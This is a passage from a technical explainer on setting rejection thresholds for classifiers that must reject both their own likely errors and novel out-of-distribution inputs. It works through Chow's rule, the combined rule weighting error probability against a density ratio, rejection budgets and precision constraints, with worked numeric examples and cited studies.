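# Setting rejection thresholds for misclassified and novel inputs when the share of novel inputs is unknown

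## Two reasons to reject an input, and one unknown number

A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list. Its designer trains it on correctly labelled examples, and it then labels new inputs. An ordinary classifier always returns a label, so a lion-or-tiger classifier labels a photograph of a car "lion" or "tiger". A classifier with a reject option can decline to label an input, which then goes to a person or to a slower, more careful procedure.

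Most reject options consist of a score and a threshold. The system computes a score for each input, which rises as the answer becomes less trustworthy, and rejects the input if the score is above the threshold. (Many papers instead use a confidence score and reject below the threshold.) Lowering the threshold lets fewer wrong answers through but rejects more correct ones, so someone has to choose where to set it. The simplest score can be computed from the output of most neural networks. Their last step, the softmax, produces one positive number per label, and these numbers add up to 1 like probabilities. The score is one minus the largest of them.

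Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish two reasons to reject a classifier's answer, ambiguity and novelty. An ambiguous input is of a familiar kind, but the classifier cannot reliably classify it, perhaps because two classes overlap or because the model is too simple for the true boundary between them. More training data of the same kind may not help. A novel input is unlike anything in the training set. A sensor may have broken, conditions may have changed since training, or the designer may not have anticipated such inputs. Kim, Koo and Hwang (2021), in *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a classifier that labels images as lions or tigers. It may misclassify a lion, and it may also be given leopards and cars, for which neither label is correct.

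A known input comes from the same distribution as the training examples (in-distribution, or ID, in most papers). A novel input comes from another distribution, and its true label is not one of the classifier's labels (out-of-distribution, or OOD).

One rule can cover both cases because the damage is much the same. Whoever acts on the answer "tiger" is misled whether the animal was a lion or a leopard. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, conclude from this that the system need not distinguish its own errors from novel inputs, since it should reject both. A rule that rejects both is a combined rejector. It may use one score or two. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, use two, accepting an input only if it passes one threshold for novelty and another for likely error.

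The argument is slightly weaker when the two kinds of rejected input are handled differently. A hospital might want a second reader for an ambiguous scan and a new scan when the image shows the wrong organ. In *Classification with Reject Option*, Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025) build a two-class rejector that marks an input as novel when neither label looks plausible and as ambiguous when both do. But accepting an input is still a single decision, and the threshold problem remains.

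### From Chow's rule to the joint problem

The theory of rejection at first dealt only with ambiguity. C. K. Chow proposed an optimal rejection rule for character recognition in 1957 and worked out the tradeoff between errors and rejections in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Let a wrong answer incur a loss of 1 and a rejection a loss of ε. The expected loss from answering is the probability that the answer is wrong, so the system should reject exactly when that probability exceeds ε. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, state the equivalent rule of rejecting when the probability of the most probable label falls below a threshold, which is determined by the relative losses from error and rejection. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that a designer who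 instead fixes a tolerable error rate, or a minimum fraction of inputs to answer, ends up with a rule of the same form. All of these results assume that every input is a known input.

Novelty detection was studied separately, under names such as "distance rejection", until Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tried using the largest softmax probability to detect both errors and novel inputs. They measured how often a randomly chosen good input gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen bad one, where guessing gives 50%. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the figure was 93% when the bad inputs were the network's own errors and 95% when they were pictures of scenes from another collection. The probabilities were unreliable as absolute values, even when they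 ranked inputs well. A classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, yet real digits still scored higher than noise 90% of the time. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the paper with coining "out-of-distribution detection". The ranking measure also became standard, but it averages over all thresholds, so it doesn't show which one to use in a deployed system.

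Research on the two tasks then separated again. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) identified four research communities that shared the stated aim of detecting a classifier's failures but tested their methods separately. When they compared these methods on many kinds of failure, the plain softmax score performed best overall. Kim and colleagues had merged the tasks a year earlier under the name "unknown detection" and found that methods good at one were often poor at the other. Xia and Bouganis renamed the problem selective classification with out-of-distribution data, or SCOD, and showed one way this conflict arises. On a network trained on 200 classes of photographs, they compared the softmax score with the energy score, which uses the network's raw outputs before the softmax. Energy separated known from novel inputs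 better because it gave misclassified known inputs scores closer to those of correctly classified ones. This improves measured novelty detection but worsens a rejector meant to catch both errors and novel inputs.

Li and colleagues wrote in 2026 that most work still treats the two tasks as separate problems. In one of their examples, two networks were trained on the same hundred classes of photographs. The one trained with CutMix, a way of blending training images, was better at spotting handwritten digits as novel but worse at telling its own mistakes from its correct predictions, so neither score alone is enough to choose between the networks.

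### The mixture and its missing parts

In use, known and novel inputs arrive together. Write p_I for the distribution of known inputs, p_O for that of novel ones, and π for the share of novel inputs, the fraction of all arriving inputs that are novel. The deployment distribution is then

p(x) = (1 − π) · p_I(x) + π · p_O(x).

*Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (Franc, Prusa and Paplham, 2023) models each input as a draw from p_O with probability π and from p_I otherwise. Setting π to 0 gives Chow's problem.

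The two-part mixture has no term for unfamiliar kinds of a known class. Jaeger and colleagues give the example of a classifier for apes and bears that is shown apes of breeds missing from its training set. These pictures are not novel, because "ape" is one of the classifier's classes, but they do not follow p_I either. A designer who expects many such inputs should treat results derived from the mixture with some caution.

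The designer usually has a calibration set of labelled known inputs, kept out of training and used to set thresholds. Sometimes there is also an unlabelled deployment sample. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) point out in *SCOD* that collecting one may only require recording the inputs a running system receives. The designer does not know π or p_O and has no labels for deployment inputs. Xia and Bouganis note that practitioners can freely set the relative cost of the two kinds of failure, but have no control over the share of novel inputs and probably know very little about it. The share also drifts, so a figure that was right at launch may be wrong a month later.

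Let h(x) be the classifier's answer for input x, and let c(x) be 1 if the rule accepts x and 0 if it rejects x.

- The conditional risk, r(x) = Σ_y p_I(y|x) · ℓ(y, h(x)), is the expected loss ℓ of the answer if x is a known input. When every wrong answer costs 1 and every right one 0 (the 0/1 loss), r(x) is the probability of error.
- The density ratio, g(x) = p_O(x) / p_I(x), measures how much likelier x is under the novel distribution than under the known one. It is infinite where known inputs never fall.
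- The known acceptance rate, φ = ∫ p_I(x) c(x) dx, is the fraction of known inputs that the rule accepts.
- The novel acceptance rate, ρ = ∫ p_O(x) c(x) dx, is the fraction of novel inputs that it wrongly accepts.
- The selective risk, ∫ p_I(x) r(x) c(x) dx / φ, is the average loss on accepted known inputs.

A low r(x) does not rule out that x is novel, because r(x) is defined on the assumption that x is known. The classifier can be sure that a leopard is a tiger. The probability that x is novel depends on both g(x) and the share of novel inputs, π. By Bayes' rule, it is πg(x) / (πg(x) + 1 − π). An input with g(x) = 3 has a 75% chance of being novel if half of all inputs are novel, but only about a 3% chance if one in a hundred is. Franc and colleagues proved that the best rejection rule puts a threshold on a weighted sum of r(x) and g(x).

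Papers on this subject define the same terms differently. In the 2023 paper by Franc, Prusa and Paplham, known inputs are the "positive" class, so the true positive rate is φ and the false positive rate is ρ. In *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, by Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), novel inputs are positive, so a false positive is a known input that the detector flags as novel. "A false positive rate of 5%" therefore means ρ = 5% in the first paper and φ = 95% in the second. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported some of their results under both conventions. Xia and Bouganis, in some of their plots, count only correctly answered known inputs as positive, and their mixing weight α is the share of known inputs, not novel ones. The meaning of "selective risk" also varies. Xia and Bouganis, like Li and colleagues, average the loss over all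 accepted inputs, including novel ones, so the figure depends on the mix. It is safest to check, for every rate, which inputs form the denominator and whether the system accepted or rejected them.

### Three rules with prices

An invented example shows the dependence on π. Accepting a misclassified known input incurs a loss of 1, and so does accepting a novel input, since no label on the list could be right. Rejecting a known input incurs a loss of 0.2, perhaps for the time a person spends on it, whether or not the classifier would have been correct. Rejecting a novel input incurs no loss.

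Rule A is lenient. It accepts 95% of known inputs, of which 4% are misclassified, and 30% of novel inputs. Rule B is strict. It accepts 70% of known inputs, of which 1% are misclassified, and 10% of novel inputs. Rule C rejects everything. Each set of rates is an operating point, which is the performance of a particular rule at a particular threshold.

The cost per known input has two parts, errors among the accepted and the charge for the rejected:

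- Rule A: 0.95 × 0.04 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.038 + 0.010 = 0.048
- Rule B: 0.70 × 0.01 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.007 + 0.060 = 0.067
- Rule C: 1 × 0.2 = 0.20

The cost per novel input is just the novel acceptance rate.

| Rule | Known acceptance rate φ | Selective risk | Novel acceptance rate ρ | Cost per known input | Cost per novel input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (lenient) | 95% | 4% | 30% | 0.048 | 0.30 |
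| B (strict) | 70% | 1% | 10% | 0.067 | 0.10 |
| C (rejects everything) | 0% | undefined | 0% | 0.20 | 0 |

B has a higher cost than A on known inputs, even though its error rate is a quarter of A's. Suppose that B accepts only inputs that A also accepts. Then, out of every 100 known inputs, A accepts 25 that B rejects, and the classifier gets about 3 of those 25 wrong. Rejecting them reduces the cost of errors by 0.031 per known input but adds 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.050 in rejection costs. Chow's reasoning also favors accepting them, since their error rate of 12% is below the rejection cost of 0.2. B's strictness helps only on novel inputs, where it reduces the cost by 0.20 per input.

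The average loss of a rule over all inputs is (1 − π) times its loss per known input plus π times its loss per novel input. Rule A has the lowest loss on known inputs and rule C has the lowest on novel ones, so the ranking of the three rules depends on π.

A calibration set provides part of this table. Out of 1,000 labelled known inputs, rule A accepts about 950 and answers about 38 of those wrongly, which is enough to calculate its cost per known input. The novel acceptance rate can't be estimated from the calibration set, which contains no novel inputs. An unlabelled deployment sample adds the fraction of all inputs that the rule accepts, which equals (1 − π)φ + πρ. If rule A accepts 88.5% of all inputs and φ is 95%, the share of novel inputs could be 10% with a novel acceptance rate of 30%, for a cost of 0.07 per input. The same data fit a share of about 19% and a novel acceptance rate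 of 60% equally well, for a cost of 0.15 per input.

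## How the best rule changes with the share and kind of novel inputs

Suppose for the moment that the designer knows both the share of novel inputs, π, and the distribution they come from, p_O. The best rejection rule then follows from a short calculation, which Franc and colleagues set out in their 2023 paper. It needs a loss for every outcome. Accepting a known input incurs an expected loss of r(x). The other three outcomes have fixed losses:

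- ε1 is the loss from rejecting a known input.
- ε2 is the loss from accepting a novel input.
- ε3 is the loss from rejecting a novel input. This is the right decision, but it may still take up someone's time.

The designer can choose any values as long as ε2 is larger than ε3. If they were equal, what the system did with novel inputs wouldn't matter. The example with rules A, B and C used ε1 = 0.2, ε2 = 1 and ε3 = 0.

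### The rule for a single input

The average loss is a total over all inputs, and the decision on one input has no effect on the loss from another. The best rule therefore makes the cheaper decision on each input separately. At a given x, known inputs arrive with density (1 − π)p_I(x) and novel inputs with density πp_O(x). Accepting x adds this much to the average loss:

(1 − π) · p_I(x) · r(x) + π · p_O(x) · ε2

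Rejecting it adds this much:

(1 − π) · p_I(x) · ε1 + π · p_O(x) · ε3

The system should accept x if accepting costs no more than rejecting. Moving the ε3 term to the other side and dividing everything by (1 − π)p_I(x) gives the rule. Accept x when

r(x) + (ε2 − ε3) · π/(1 − π) · g(x) ≤ ε1.

The left-hand side is a score, and the threshold is the loss from rejecting a known input. If the two are equal, accepting and rejecting x are equally good. g(x) is infinite where known inputs never occur, so the rule rejects x there whenever the share of novel inputs is above zero.

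When π = 0, the second term disappears and the rule is to accept when r(x) ≤ ε1. This is Chow's rule, in the form Franc and colleagues use in their 2021 paper on rejection without novel inputs. Narasimhan and colleagues derived the same combined rule in different notation. They also considered the opposite extreme, in which the classifier's own errors carry no weight, so r(x) disappears and the system should reject when g(x) is too high.

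The share π appears in the rule only through the odds π/(1 − π), which are always multiplied by the loss difference ε2 − ε3. A share of 10% and a loss difference of 1 give g(x) a weight of 0.11, and so do a share of 1% and a loss difference of 11. A tenfold error in the share is therefore about as harmful as a tenfold error in the loss difference.

Novel inputs affect whether the system should answer, but not which label it should give. The loss ε2 is the same for every label, so the best label is still the one that would have the lowest expected loss if x were a known input. The designer can therefore train the classifier as usual and design the rejection rule afterwards.

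### Two inputs that change places

Let ε1 = 0.2 and ε2 − ε3 = 1, as before, and consider two inputs. The classifier has a 15% chance of misclassifying x1 if it is known (r = 0.15), but x1 looks very typical of known inputs (g = 0.05). The classifier is almost certain about x2 (r = 0.02), which looks less typical (g = 0.4). The table shows their scores at several shares of novel inputs. The rule accepts inputs with scores up to 0.2.

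| Share of novel inputs π | Weight on g(x) | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.150 | 0.020 | accept both |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.156 | 0.064 | accept both |
| 27% | 0.37 | 0.169 | 0.168 | accept both |
| 40% | 0.67 | 0.183 | 0.287 | accept x1, reject x2 |
| 60% | 1.50 | 0.225 | 0.620 | reject both |

The score of x2 reaches 0.2 when the weight is 0.18/0.4 = 0.45, or a novel-input share of about 31%. For x1, the weight must be 0.05/0.05 = 1, or a share of 50%.

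When 40% of inputs are novel, rejecting x2 has a lower expected loss than accepting it, even though x2 is probably a known input. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is known is 79%, and if it is, the classifier is right 98% of the time. But there is a 21% chance that x2 is novel, and accepting a novel input has a loss of 1. With ε3 = 0, accepting x2 has an expected loss of 0.79 × 0.02 + 0.21 × 1, or about 0.23, while rejecting it has an expected loss of 0.79 × 0.2, or about 0.16.

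The best rule depends on the losses as well as the share of novel inputs. If a person has to spend as much time on a rejected novel input as on a rejected known one, ε3 is 0.2 and ε2 − ε3 falls to 0.8. This raises the share at which the rule starts to reject x2 from 31% to 36%.

x1 scores higher than x2 until the share of novel inputs reaches about 27%. The scores are equal there because 0.15 + 0.05w = 0.02 + 0.4w when w, the weight on g(x), is 0.37. Suppose a designer built the score for a share of 10% and learns that the share has risen to 40%. The designer has to change the weight as well as the threshold, because the right decision at 40% is to keep x1 and reject x2, and no threshold on the old score does that. The old score is 0.156 for x1 and 0.064 for x2, so lowering the threshold to reject more inputs would reject x1 first.

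Each input can be plotted as a point, with r(x) on the horizontal axis and g(x) on the vertical axis, as Franc and colleagues do with photographs in their 2024 paper. A straight line then separates the accepted inputs, which lie below and to the left of it, from the rejected ones. When the share of novel inputs changes, the line pivots about the point where r = ε1 and g = 0. At a share of zero the line is vertical, because g(x) doesn't matter. It meets the vertical axis at g = 1.8 when the share is 10% and at g = 0.2 when the share is 50%, and it flattens towards the horizontal axis as the share approaches 100%. Changing the threshold on a fixed score, by contrast, shifts the line without rotating it.

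The pivot also means that the rule rejects any input with r(x) above ε1, whatever the share of novel inputs. The share can change the decision only for inputs that Chow's rule would accept.

Neither task has this difficulty on its own. Chow's rule always uses r(x), and only the threshold depends on the losses. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) say that the best score for detecting novel inputs is g(x), whether the designer limits one kind of error or weighs the two against each other, and that only the threshold varies. They add that the best score changes once detection has to serve the classifier's own task.

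The 2023 paper by Franc and colleagues includes a small test of this on artificial data. Each input is a single number, and the three known classes form bell curves centred at −1, 1 and 3. The novel inputs make up 25% of the total and form a much narrower bell curve, also centred at 3, so they lie in the middle of a known class, where the classifier's answers are fairly reliable. At x = 3, the classifier's error probability is about 9%, while g(x) is about 5.

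The test required each rule to accept at least 70% of known inputs and at most 20% of novel ones, instead of setting losses. These requirements lead to a rule of the same form with a different weight. No threshold on r(x) alone met both requirements. A threshold on g(x) alone met them with an error rate of 15.7% on the accepted known inputs. The fixed combination r(x) + 0.2g(x) lowered this error rate to 14.3%, and choosing the weight freely lowered it to 13.3%, so the gain from the right weight was fairly small here.

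### The same share, a different kind of novel input

A change in the kind of novel inputs can change the best rule even if their share stays the same. If π stays at 40% but x1 and x2 swap their values of g(x), x1 now has g = 0.4 and x2 has g = 0.05. The known inputs and the classifier have not changed, so r(x) stays the same. The scores are now 0.15 + 0.67 × 0.4 = 0.417 for x1 and 0.02 + 0.67 × 0.05 = 0.053 for x2. The rule therefore rejects x1 and accepts x2, the opposite of what it did before the swap.

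For example, an animal classifier might at first receive stray pictures of one unlisted species and later receive pictures of another. Even if the fraction of pictures showing unlisted species stays the same, the regions where the classifier should reject inputs change.

The classifier's confidence cannot reflect such a change. Narasimhan and colleagues illustrate this with ten classes, one of which is missing from the training data. They construct two situations in which an input has very different probabilities of belonging to the missing class, but the same probabilities for the nine known classes, given that it belongs to one of them. A rule based on the largest softmax probability makes the same decisions in both situations, because the softmax divides all of the probability among the known classes, but the best rule may make different ones. In another of their simulations, with three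 known classes and one missing, the novel inputs received higher confidence than the known ones, so rejecting the least confident answers would have removed the wrong inputs.

They also describe the combined rule as a confidence threshold that varies by input. With 0/1 loss and the symbols used here, the system should accept x only if the probability of its top label is at least 1 − ε1 plus the weighted g(x). When 40% of inputs are novel, x1 in the original example needs a probability of 0.83 and has 0.85, so it should be accepted. The threshold for x2 is 1.07, which no probability can reach, so it should be rejected.

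### Near and far novelty

Researchers often divide novel inputs into near and far, according to how much their subjects resemble the known classes. The 2024 paper by Franc and colleagues includes examples of both for a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. One near set contains a marbled newt, which resembles the common newt, a known class. The far sets include plants and close-ups of textures such as braided or wrinkled surfaces.

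In the model, the distinction depends on how g(x) varies. Averaged over known inputs, g(x) equals the fraction of novel inputs that fall where known inputs can also occur. For far novelty, this fraction is close to zero. A novel input might have g = 1,000 and a typical known one g = 0.001. If r is 0.02 for both, the rule in the example rejects the novel input once the share of novel inputs reaches about 0.02%, but does not reject the known one until the share passes 99%. For far novelty, the designer therefore hardly needs to know the share if the estimate of g(x) is good.

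Near novelty leaves more inputs with intermediate values of g(x), for which the decision depends strongly on the share. With r = 0.02, the rule rejects an input with g = 2 once the share exceeds about 8%, and an input with g = 0.5 once it exceeds about 26%. In the worst case, novel inputs follow the same distribution as known ones, so g(x) is 1 everywhere and the system cannot distinguish them. It can only apply a stricter limit on error probability to every input. At a share of 10% the rule accepts inputs with an error probability of up to 0.09, and above 17% it rejects everything.

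A novel input can be near in subject without being near in this sense. An expert can tell the two newts apart, so a perfect g(x) computed from the full photographs might separate them completely. In practice, the designer has to estimate g(x) from data, usually from features that the network computes for classification, and those features may be similar for the two species.

In the 2024 paper, Franc and colleagues measured performance on five sets of novel images. They averaged the selective risk and the novel acceptance rate with equal weight, then averaged the result over all known acceptance rates. This measure does not depend on the share of novel inputs, so differences between the rows below come from the kind of novelty. The figures are percentages, and lower is better.

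| Novel images | Kind | Softmax score alone | g(x) alone | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard (980 other object categories) | near | 17.5 | 14.1 | 6.1 |
| NINCO (mostly species, including the newt) | near | 13.6 | 14.0 | 8.1 |
| iNaturalist (plants) | far | 9.4 | 11.2 | 4.4 |
| Textures | far | 12.2 | 11.8 | 4.5 |
| OpenImage-O (mixed subjects) | far | 11.1 | 14.0 | 7.4 |

The softmax score did worse on both near sets than on any of the far ones. Neither single score was better on every set, but the weighted sum always beat both, by between a third and about 60% of the better one's figure. g(x) was estimated by training on separate images from the same novel sets, which a designer would rarely have. The table is therefore evidence that the formula is right, but a rather optimistic guide to what a deployed system can achieve.

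The proof that a weighted sum is optimal covers only the true r(x) and g(x), so a straight boundary may not be best when rough estimates replace them. Xia and Bouganis's method, SIRC, uses a curved boundary instead. It relies mainly on the softmax score and gives the novelty score more influence as the input looks more unusual. They set the curve's position and steepness from the average and spread of the novelty score on known inputs, without using the share or kind of novel inputs. When Franc and colleagues replaced g(x) with existing novelty scores, the best version of SIRC beat the best weighted sum on the newt set and on SSB-Hard (17.0 against 17.4 on the latter), but the weighted sum was better on plants (6.8 against 7.7).

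### How much the choice of method depends on each

Xia and Bouganis report that the relative performance of methods depends on the share of novel inputs, their distribution and the relative losses. Results from Narasimhan and colleagues can be used to compare the effects of the share and kind of novel inputs. They used a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, and tested eleven methods on five sets of novel images. They measured the average loss on accepted inputs, including novel ones, summarised over different amounts of rejection.

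The best method depended heavily on the kind of novel input, so a method chosen by testing on one kind can perform badly on another. One method combined the softmax score with a "residual" score, which measures how far the network's internal features differ from those typical of known inputs. When half of the inputs were novel, this method had the lowest loss of the eleven on pictures of house numbers (0.204) but the highest on textures (0.461), where the softmax score alone had a loss of 0.350.

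The share had a smaller effect on the ranking. On house numbers, the plain softmax score was slightly better than a network with an extra "reject" class when 25% of the inputs were novel (0.171 against 0.175), but clearly worse at 75% (0.501 against 0.460). The difference at 25% is too small to mean much, since the reported margins of error for these two methods at a 50% share are about 0.02. The best of the eleven methods was the same at 25% and 75% on four of the five sets. On the fifth it changed, but the best method at 25% led by only 0.002.

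The test does not show that a designer can ignore the share of novel inputs. It compared methods at their best settings, with each method's threshold or loss settings adjusted to reach each amount of rejection, and did not measure the harm from leaving a setting unchanged.

Paplhám and colleagues found much less dependence on the kind of novelty. They ranked fourteen methods by how well each detected near and far novel images. The two rankings were very similar for CIFAR-10 photographs, with a correlation of 0.92. The correlation was 0.74 for a system that estimates ages from faces, where the near images were drawn, doll and animal faces and the far ones were ordinary photographs of objects and places. But the study tested only detection and left out the classifier's errors, and combining several far sets may hide differences that show up on a single set. The CIFAR-100 results are probably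 more relevant to choosing a combined rejector.

### Known classes under changed conditions

Unfamiliar examples of a known class fit neither p_I nor p_O, and a change of conditions can produce many of them at once. For example, if a hospital buys a new scanner or a camera lens gets dirty, the classifier may receive blurred or oddly coloured pictures of things it was trained to recognise.

Adding a third component shows what goes wrong. Let σ be the share of such shifted inputs, p_S their distribution and r_S(x) the classifier's expected loss on them. The same comparison of accepting and rejecting now says to accept x when

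(1 − π − σ) · p_I(x) · (r(x) − ε1) + σ · p_S(x) · (r_S(x) − ε1) + π · p_O(x) · (ε2 − ε3) ≤ 0.

Novel inputs always weaken the case for accepting. Shifted inputs strengthen it if the classifier still handles them well and weaken it otherwise. If the classifier labels 90% of the new scanner's images correctly, accepting one gives an average loss of 0.1 and rejecting it gives a loss of 0.2, so the system should accept. But if the designer's estimate of g(x) treats these images as novel, the rule assigns a loss of 1 to accepting each one and will tend to reject them. Suppose instead that a dirty lens makes the classifier mislabel 40% of the images. If the rule treats them as known inputs and uses an r(x) of 0.02, estimated from clean images, it wrongly accepts them.

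A calibration set collected before the change contains no shifted inputs, so it cannot be used to estimate r_S(x). Tests of novelty detection may not help either. Paplhám and colleagues note that the standard task is the same whether the unusual inputs come from a new class, corrupted data or a different domain. A detector that flags every blurred picture of a known class can score well on such a test, even if the classifier would have labelled most of them correctly.

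*Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition* (Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev, 2026) studies this problem in systems that compare an input with a gallery of known identities, as in face recognition. Its model includes a prior probability that the person is not in the gallery, which corresponds to π. A badly blurred photograph of someone who is in the gallery may resemble none of the stored faces. The model then gives "unknown" a probability close to 1, so the system wrongly rejects the photograph, and the rejection appears to carry almost no risk of error.

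The remedy uses a second output of the network, which indicates how precisely it has located the face among all possible faces. A sharp picture of a stranger matches one particular unknown person, while a blurred picture could match many. The method flags a rejection as doubtful if the probability of "unknown" is high but the picture could match many people. A person can then look at the picture or take another photograph. The complete method, which also scores other kinds of error, ranked doubtful decisions better than an earlier method on five of nine benchmarks. It would probably be less useful for a new camera that produces sharp pictures with different colours, since those pictures may not look imprecise.

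### Where rule B overtakes rule A

A designer may not be able to change the weight between r(x) and g(x), and may only have a few finished rules to choose from, such as the lenient rule A and the strict rule B. Their average losses per input are:

- Rule A: 0.048 · (1 − π) + 0.30 · π
- Rule B: 0.067 · (1 − π) + 0.10 · π

Rule B's average loss is 0.019 higher than rule A's on known inputs and 0.20 lower on novel inputs. If π is the share of novel inputs, the two rules are equally good when 0.019 · (1 − π) = 0.20 · π, which gives a share of about 8.7%. Rule A is better below that share and rule B above it.

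The crossing point also depends on the kind of novel input, because the 0.20 is the difference between the rates at which A and B accept novel inputs, 30% and 10%. If the novel inputs are much nearer to the known classes, so that A accepts 80% of them and B accepts 70%, the difference falls to 0.10, and B does better than A only when the share of novel inputs is above 16%. If they are so far from the known classes that A accepts 5% and B accepts 1%, the crossing point is about 32%, because A already rejects nearly all of them and B's extra strictness mostly affects known inputs.

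## Goals that depend on the share and goals that do not

The crossing point between rules A and B applies when the goal is the lowest average loss per input. A designer might instead want to limit the fraction of inputs sent to human reviewers, or the fraction of known inputs the system rejects. A goal depends on the share of novel inputs, π, if it is defined as a fraction of all inputs or of all accepted inputs, but not if it is defined as a fraction of known inputs alone or of novel inputs alone.

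Average loss depends on the unknown share, and it also requires the designer to put the classifier's errors and the three losses ε1, ε2 and ε3 on one scale. Franc and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that this is difficult when the units differ. For example, a system that estimates ages from faces may measure its errors in years, while a rejection takes up minutes of someone's time, and it is not obvious how many minutes should count the same as a year of error.

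### A budget for rejections

Narasimhan and colleagues limit the fraction of all inputs that the system may reject, because they think practitioners find this quantity more intuitive. If reviewers can handle 200 of every 1,000 inputs, the rejection budget b is 20%. The designer also chooses a weight c_fn between 0 and 1 for accepting novel inputs, which leaves 1 − c_fn for the classifier's errors. The goal is to minimise

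(1 − c_fn) · ∫ p_I(x) r(x) c(x) dx + c_fn · ρ

while keeping the total rejected within the budget:

(1 − π)(1 − φ) + π(1 − ρ) ≤ b.

With 0/1 loss, the integral is the fraction of known inputs that the system accepts and misclassifies, which is 0.038 for rule A. The share of novel inputs appears only in the budget.

The standard way to solve such a problem is to charge a price λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, for each unit of budget used, and then to find the λ at which the best rule just fits the budget. Adding λ times the total rejected, minus λb, gives

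(1 − c_fn) · ∫ p_I(x) r(x) c(x) dx + c_fn · ρ + λ · [(1 − π)(1 − φ) + π(1 − ρ) − b].

Collecting the terms in ρ and in 1 − φ turns this into

(1 − c_fn) · ∫ p_I(x) r(x) c(x) dx + (c_fn − λπ) · ρ + λ(1 − π) · (1 − φ) + λ(π − b).

The last term is the same for every rule. The weight on accepted novel inputs is therefore c_fn − λπ, and the weight on rejected known inputs is λ(1 − π). Making the cheaper decision at each x, as with average loss, gives the rule. Accept x when

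(1 − c_fn) · r(x) + (c_fn − λπ) · g(x) ≤ λ(1 − π).

The weight on accepted novel inputs is below c_fn because accepting one saves a place in the budget. Narasimhan and colleagues reach the same two expressions in an appendix, but they appear to have swapped the labels. In their main text, c_in is the cost of rejecting a known input and c_out is the cost of accepting a novel one. The appendix reverses these, so anyone using its values in the main rule should swap them first.

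Moving the λ terms to one side makes the rule easier to understand. The system should reject x when

(1 − c_fn) · r(x) + c_fn · g(x) > λ · [(1 − π) + πg(x)].

The left-hand side is the benefit of rejecting x, and the bracket is the budget this uses, both relative to p_I(x). The best rule rejects the inputs with the highest benefit per rejection until the budget runs out, and λ is the benefit per rejection at that point.

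Suppose that inputs fall into three groups, that c_fn is 0.5 and that the budget is 20%.

| Group | Fraction of known inputs | Fraction of novel inputs | Error probability r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80% | 10% | 0.02 |
| Ambiguous | 15% | 10% | 0.40 |
| Odd | 5% | 80% | 0.10 |

Rejecting an odd input brings the most benefit. When the share of novel inputs is 10%, odd inputs make up 12.5% of all inputs, so a system with a 20% rejection budget can reject all of them and use the remaining 7.5% to reject about half of the ambiguous ones. λ is then 0.55. When the share is 30%, odd inputs make up 27.5%, which is more than the budget. The system rejects 73% of them and accepts every ambiguous input, and λ rises to 1.46. Under a fixed budget, then, a larger share of novel inputs makes the best rule more lenient, whereas it makes the rule stricter when the goal is average loss.

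A better detector cannot remove this effect. If 30% of inputs are novel and the system may reject only 20% of all inputs, at least 10% of all inputs are novel and accepted, which is at least one in eight accepted inputs. A budget can also exclude the rule with the lower expected loss. Rule B rejects 30% of known inputs and 90% of novel ones, so it stays within a 35% budget only when the share of novel inputs is below 8.3%. With the losses used earlier, B is better than A only when the share is above 8.7%, so this budget excludes B whenever B is the better choice.

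The goal also has a peculiarity, which is that it weighs a fraction of novel inputs against a fraction of known ones, however many of each arrive. When novel inputs are very common, lowering ρ by one percentage point takes many rejections. With a tight budget, λπ can then exceed c_fn, and the weight on g(x) becomes negative, so that looking novel counts in an input's favour. A designer who wants to count faults can avoid this by multiplying the first term of the goal by 1 − π and the second by π. The best rule is then to accept x when

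(1 − c_fn) · r(x) + (c_fn − λ) · π/(1 − π) · g(x) ≤ λ.

This is the cost-based rule with the same loss, λ, for every rejection, whether the input is known or novel.

To find λ, Narasimhan and colleagues estimate r(x) and g(x) once, build a rule for each of many values of λ, and choose the best rule that fits the budget. This requires an estimate of π. Keeping to the budget is easier than finding the best rule, because the designer can count rejected inputs in the system's log. With any fixed score, the designer can set the threshold so that the system would have rejected the highest-scoring 20% of a recent unlabelled deployment sample.

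### A minimum precision

Another goal concerns the accepted inputs. Franc and colleagues define precision, κ, as the fraction of accepted inputs that are known:

κ = (1 − π)φ / [(1 − π)φ + πρ].

The designer sets minimums for κ and φ, then looks for the rule that meets both with the lowest selective risk. Precision alone would not be enough, because a misclassified known input would count as a good one.

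Rearranging the formula turns the minimum precision κ_min into a cap on the novel acceptance rate:

ρ ≤ φ · (1 − π)/π · (1 − κ_min)/κ_min.

The cap gets tighter as the share rises. If both κ_min and φ are 95%, the cap equals 0.05(1 − π)/π. This exceeds 1 when the share is below about 4.8%, so even a system that accepted every novel input would meet the requirement. The cap is 45% at a share of 10% and about 12% at a share of 30%. Rule A, which accepts 30% of novel inputs, has a precision of at least 95% only up to a share of 14%, and Rule B only up to 27%.

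In the 2023 test on artificial data, where the share was 25%, Franc and colleagues also tried requiring a precision of at least 90% and a known acceptance rate of at least 70%. By the formula above, this allows a novel acceptance rate of up to 23%, slightly above the 20% cap they had set directly on ρ. The lowest achievable error rate on accepted known inputs fell from 13.3% to 12.9%. The two kinds of requirement are interchangeable at a single known share but stop being equivalent when the share changes.

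### Limits on the two acceptance rates

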